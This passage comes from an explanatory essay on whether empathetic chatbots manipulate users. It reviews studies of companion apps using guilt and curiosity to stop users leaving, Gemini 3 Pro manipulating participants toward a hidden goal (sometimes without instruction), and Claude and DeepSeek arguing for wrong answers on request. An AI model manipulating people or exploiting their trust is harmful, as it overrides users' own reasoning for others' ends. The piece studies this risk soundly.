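| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

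All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral goodbye did. According to the abstract, engagement rose by up to 14 times, but the multiple is that large because people who got the neutral reply wrote hardly anything. The most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half.

That tactic worked by making people curious. The plea that appealed most openly to guilt prolonged conversations the least and made many people want to quit the app. The researchers found no sign that guilt or enjoyment kept people talking. Anger did lead people to write more, often to tell Jessie off. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after one of these replies, three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and more than 40% were polite about it. One person reassured Jessie and told it to take care of itself.

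The experiment shows that a chatbot can use people's curiosity and good manners to make them do something they didn't intend. It doesn't show that this takes emotional skill, since Jessie's last line was the same whatever the person had talked about. Rapport didn't seem to matter either, since in a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity tactic worked just as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. But ten extra minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor test of the attachment that some users form over months, and a plea that makes them feel guilty might work much better on those users.

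### Google DeepMind's tests of manipulation

The most direct evidence on manipulation comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model at the end of 2025. The study defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. It recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and measured what they did as well as what they believed.

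Participants formed an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. One group then read cards with one-sided arguments, while the other two chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of pushing them toward one option. The researchers told Gemini to use manipulative techniques on one of these two groups, and not to deceive the other or make things up. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion, for instance by signing a petition or putting part of their bonus payment into the investment.

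Gemini was most effective on finance, where both versions changed more people's choices and led more people to risk their bonus than the cards did. On public policy, both versions changed more opinions and won more support for petitions, but they didn't significantly increase donations. On health, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences, and neither version significantly changed what people did. A model's success in one area is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in another.

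In the policy chats, Gemini used at least one of eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency, in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when not. But in most comparisons, it was about equally effective with and without the instructions.

Appeals to fear and guilt, the most emotional of the techniques, were correlated with less change in people's beliefs and actions. Casting other people as enemies and making participants doubt their surroundings were correlated with more change in beliefs. These are only correlations, and the researchers tested many of them without adjusting for the number of tests. Gemini may also have used fear and guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make the appeals look less effective than they were. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly choose which conversations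 include an appeal to fear.

The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether Gemini manipulates better than a person. The researchers also name mental health, companionship and romance as areas that still need testing. Emotional skill would presumably help most in these areas.

### Are the more empathetic models more persuasive?

None of the persuasion studies described here tested the argument directly by measuring emotional skill and persuasion in the same models. But two of the models appear in both kinds of research. DeepSeek V3 scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, though in separate studies. Overall, Claude persuaded quiz takers significantly better than paid humans did, while DeepSeek did not. Two models tested by different teams can't establish a pattern, but these results don't fit the idea that emotional understanding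 is what makes a model persuasive.

Comparing many models would help only up to a point, because a model with better emotional skills usually differs in other ways too. For example, it may know more facts, which would also make it more persuasive. A cleaner experiment would train a warm version and a neutral version of a single model, much as Ibrahim and colleagues did when they found that warmth training increased errors. Both versions would try to talk people into a choice that costs them money, with the same facts and the same length limit, so any difference in success would come from the warmth.

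### Does warmth give a manipulator an opening?

Warmth may determine whether people listen to an argument at all, even if it doesn't make the argument more convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would spend nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot without being paid. Companion apps don't have this problem, because their users choose to come back and talk. De Freitas and colleagues also cite research in which people trusted human-like AI systems more, told them more about themselves and complied with them more often.

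What people confide could then make a model more persuasive. The personal data in the political experiments were mainly demographics and opinions, and they added less than half a point to persuasion. The details someone shares with a companion about their divorce and debts are far more useful. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages AI tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

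On the other hand, comforting people and manipulating them are very different tasks. Someone who asks for comfort wants the chatbot to succeed and often cooperates, while someone being pushed toward a bad investment has a reason to resist and may get angry or suspicious, as many participants did with Jessie and Claude. Models' poor results at refusing simulated users' demands also suggest that they are much weaker when the other person doesn't want what they are offering.

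Warmth training can work against persuasion, because it makes models more likely to agree with what users already believe. A flattering chatbot can do harm by confirming a user's delusion or bad plan, but manipulation requires steering the user toward something they didn't already believe or intend.

It seems plausible that warmth gives a model more opportunities to manipulate people, by affecting who talks to it, for how long and about what. There is a weaker case that warmth makes the model more convincing once someone is listening. Empathy ratings are some evidence about opportunity, since people are more likely to return to a chatbot that makes them feel heard, but they are hardly any evidence about whether it can persuade someone who resists. An experiment could test the effect of opportunity by having people use a companion chatbot for several weeks and then having it recommend something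 that benefits the company at the user's expense.

### Whose goals does the model serve?

A model that could manipulate people wouldn't necessarily do so. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's argument, lists the AI's power to control people and resources separately from the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a system's abilities don't determine its final goals. On that view, a model with an excellent understanding of feelings could have kind goals or terrible ones. Côté and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about people, who seemed to use their knowledge of emotions for whatever goals they already had.

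Researchers gave the models their goals in the persuasion experiments, so the results show what models can do and which instructions they will follow. Claude and DeepSeek followed instructions to argue for wrong answers despite their safety training. Gemini comes closest to showing an inclination to manipulate, since it used manipulative techniques in about one in eleven replies even when it wasn't told to. But it was still pursuing a goal the researchers had set, and it might have used none of these techniques in an ordinary conversation.

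For now, the goals that matter most are probably those of the companies and people who run the models. Most companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they profit when users stay longer. Flourish, which sold no such extras at the time and belongs to a company with a legal commitment to public benefit, was the only one of the six that never tried to stop a user from leaving. This suggests that incentives may explain the difference, but one app can't prove it. Among the other five, Chai had the lowest rate of such attempts even though it carries advertising. We also can't tell from the replies whether anyone at these companies planned them. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, and a model playing a jealous lover may beg someone to stay because jealous lovers talk that way in the stories it learned from.
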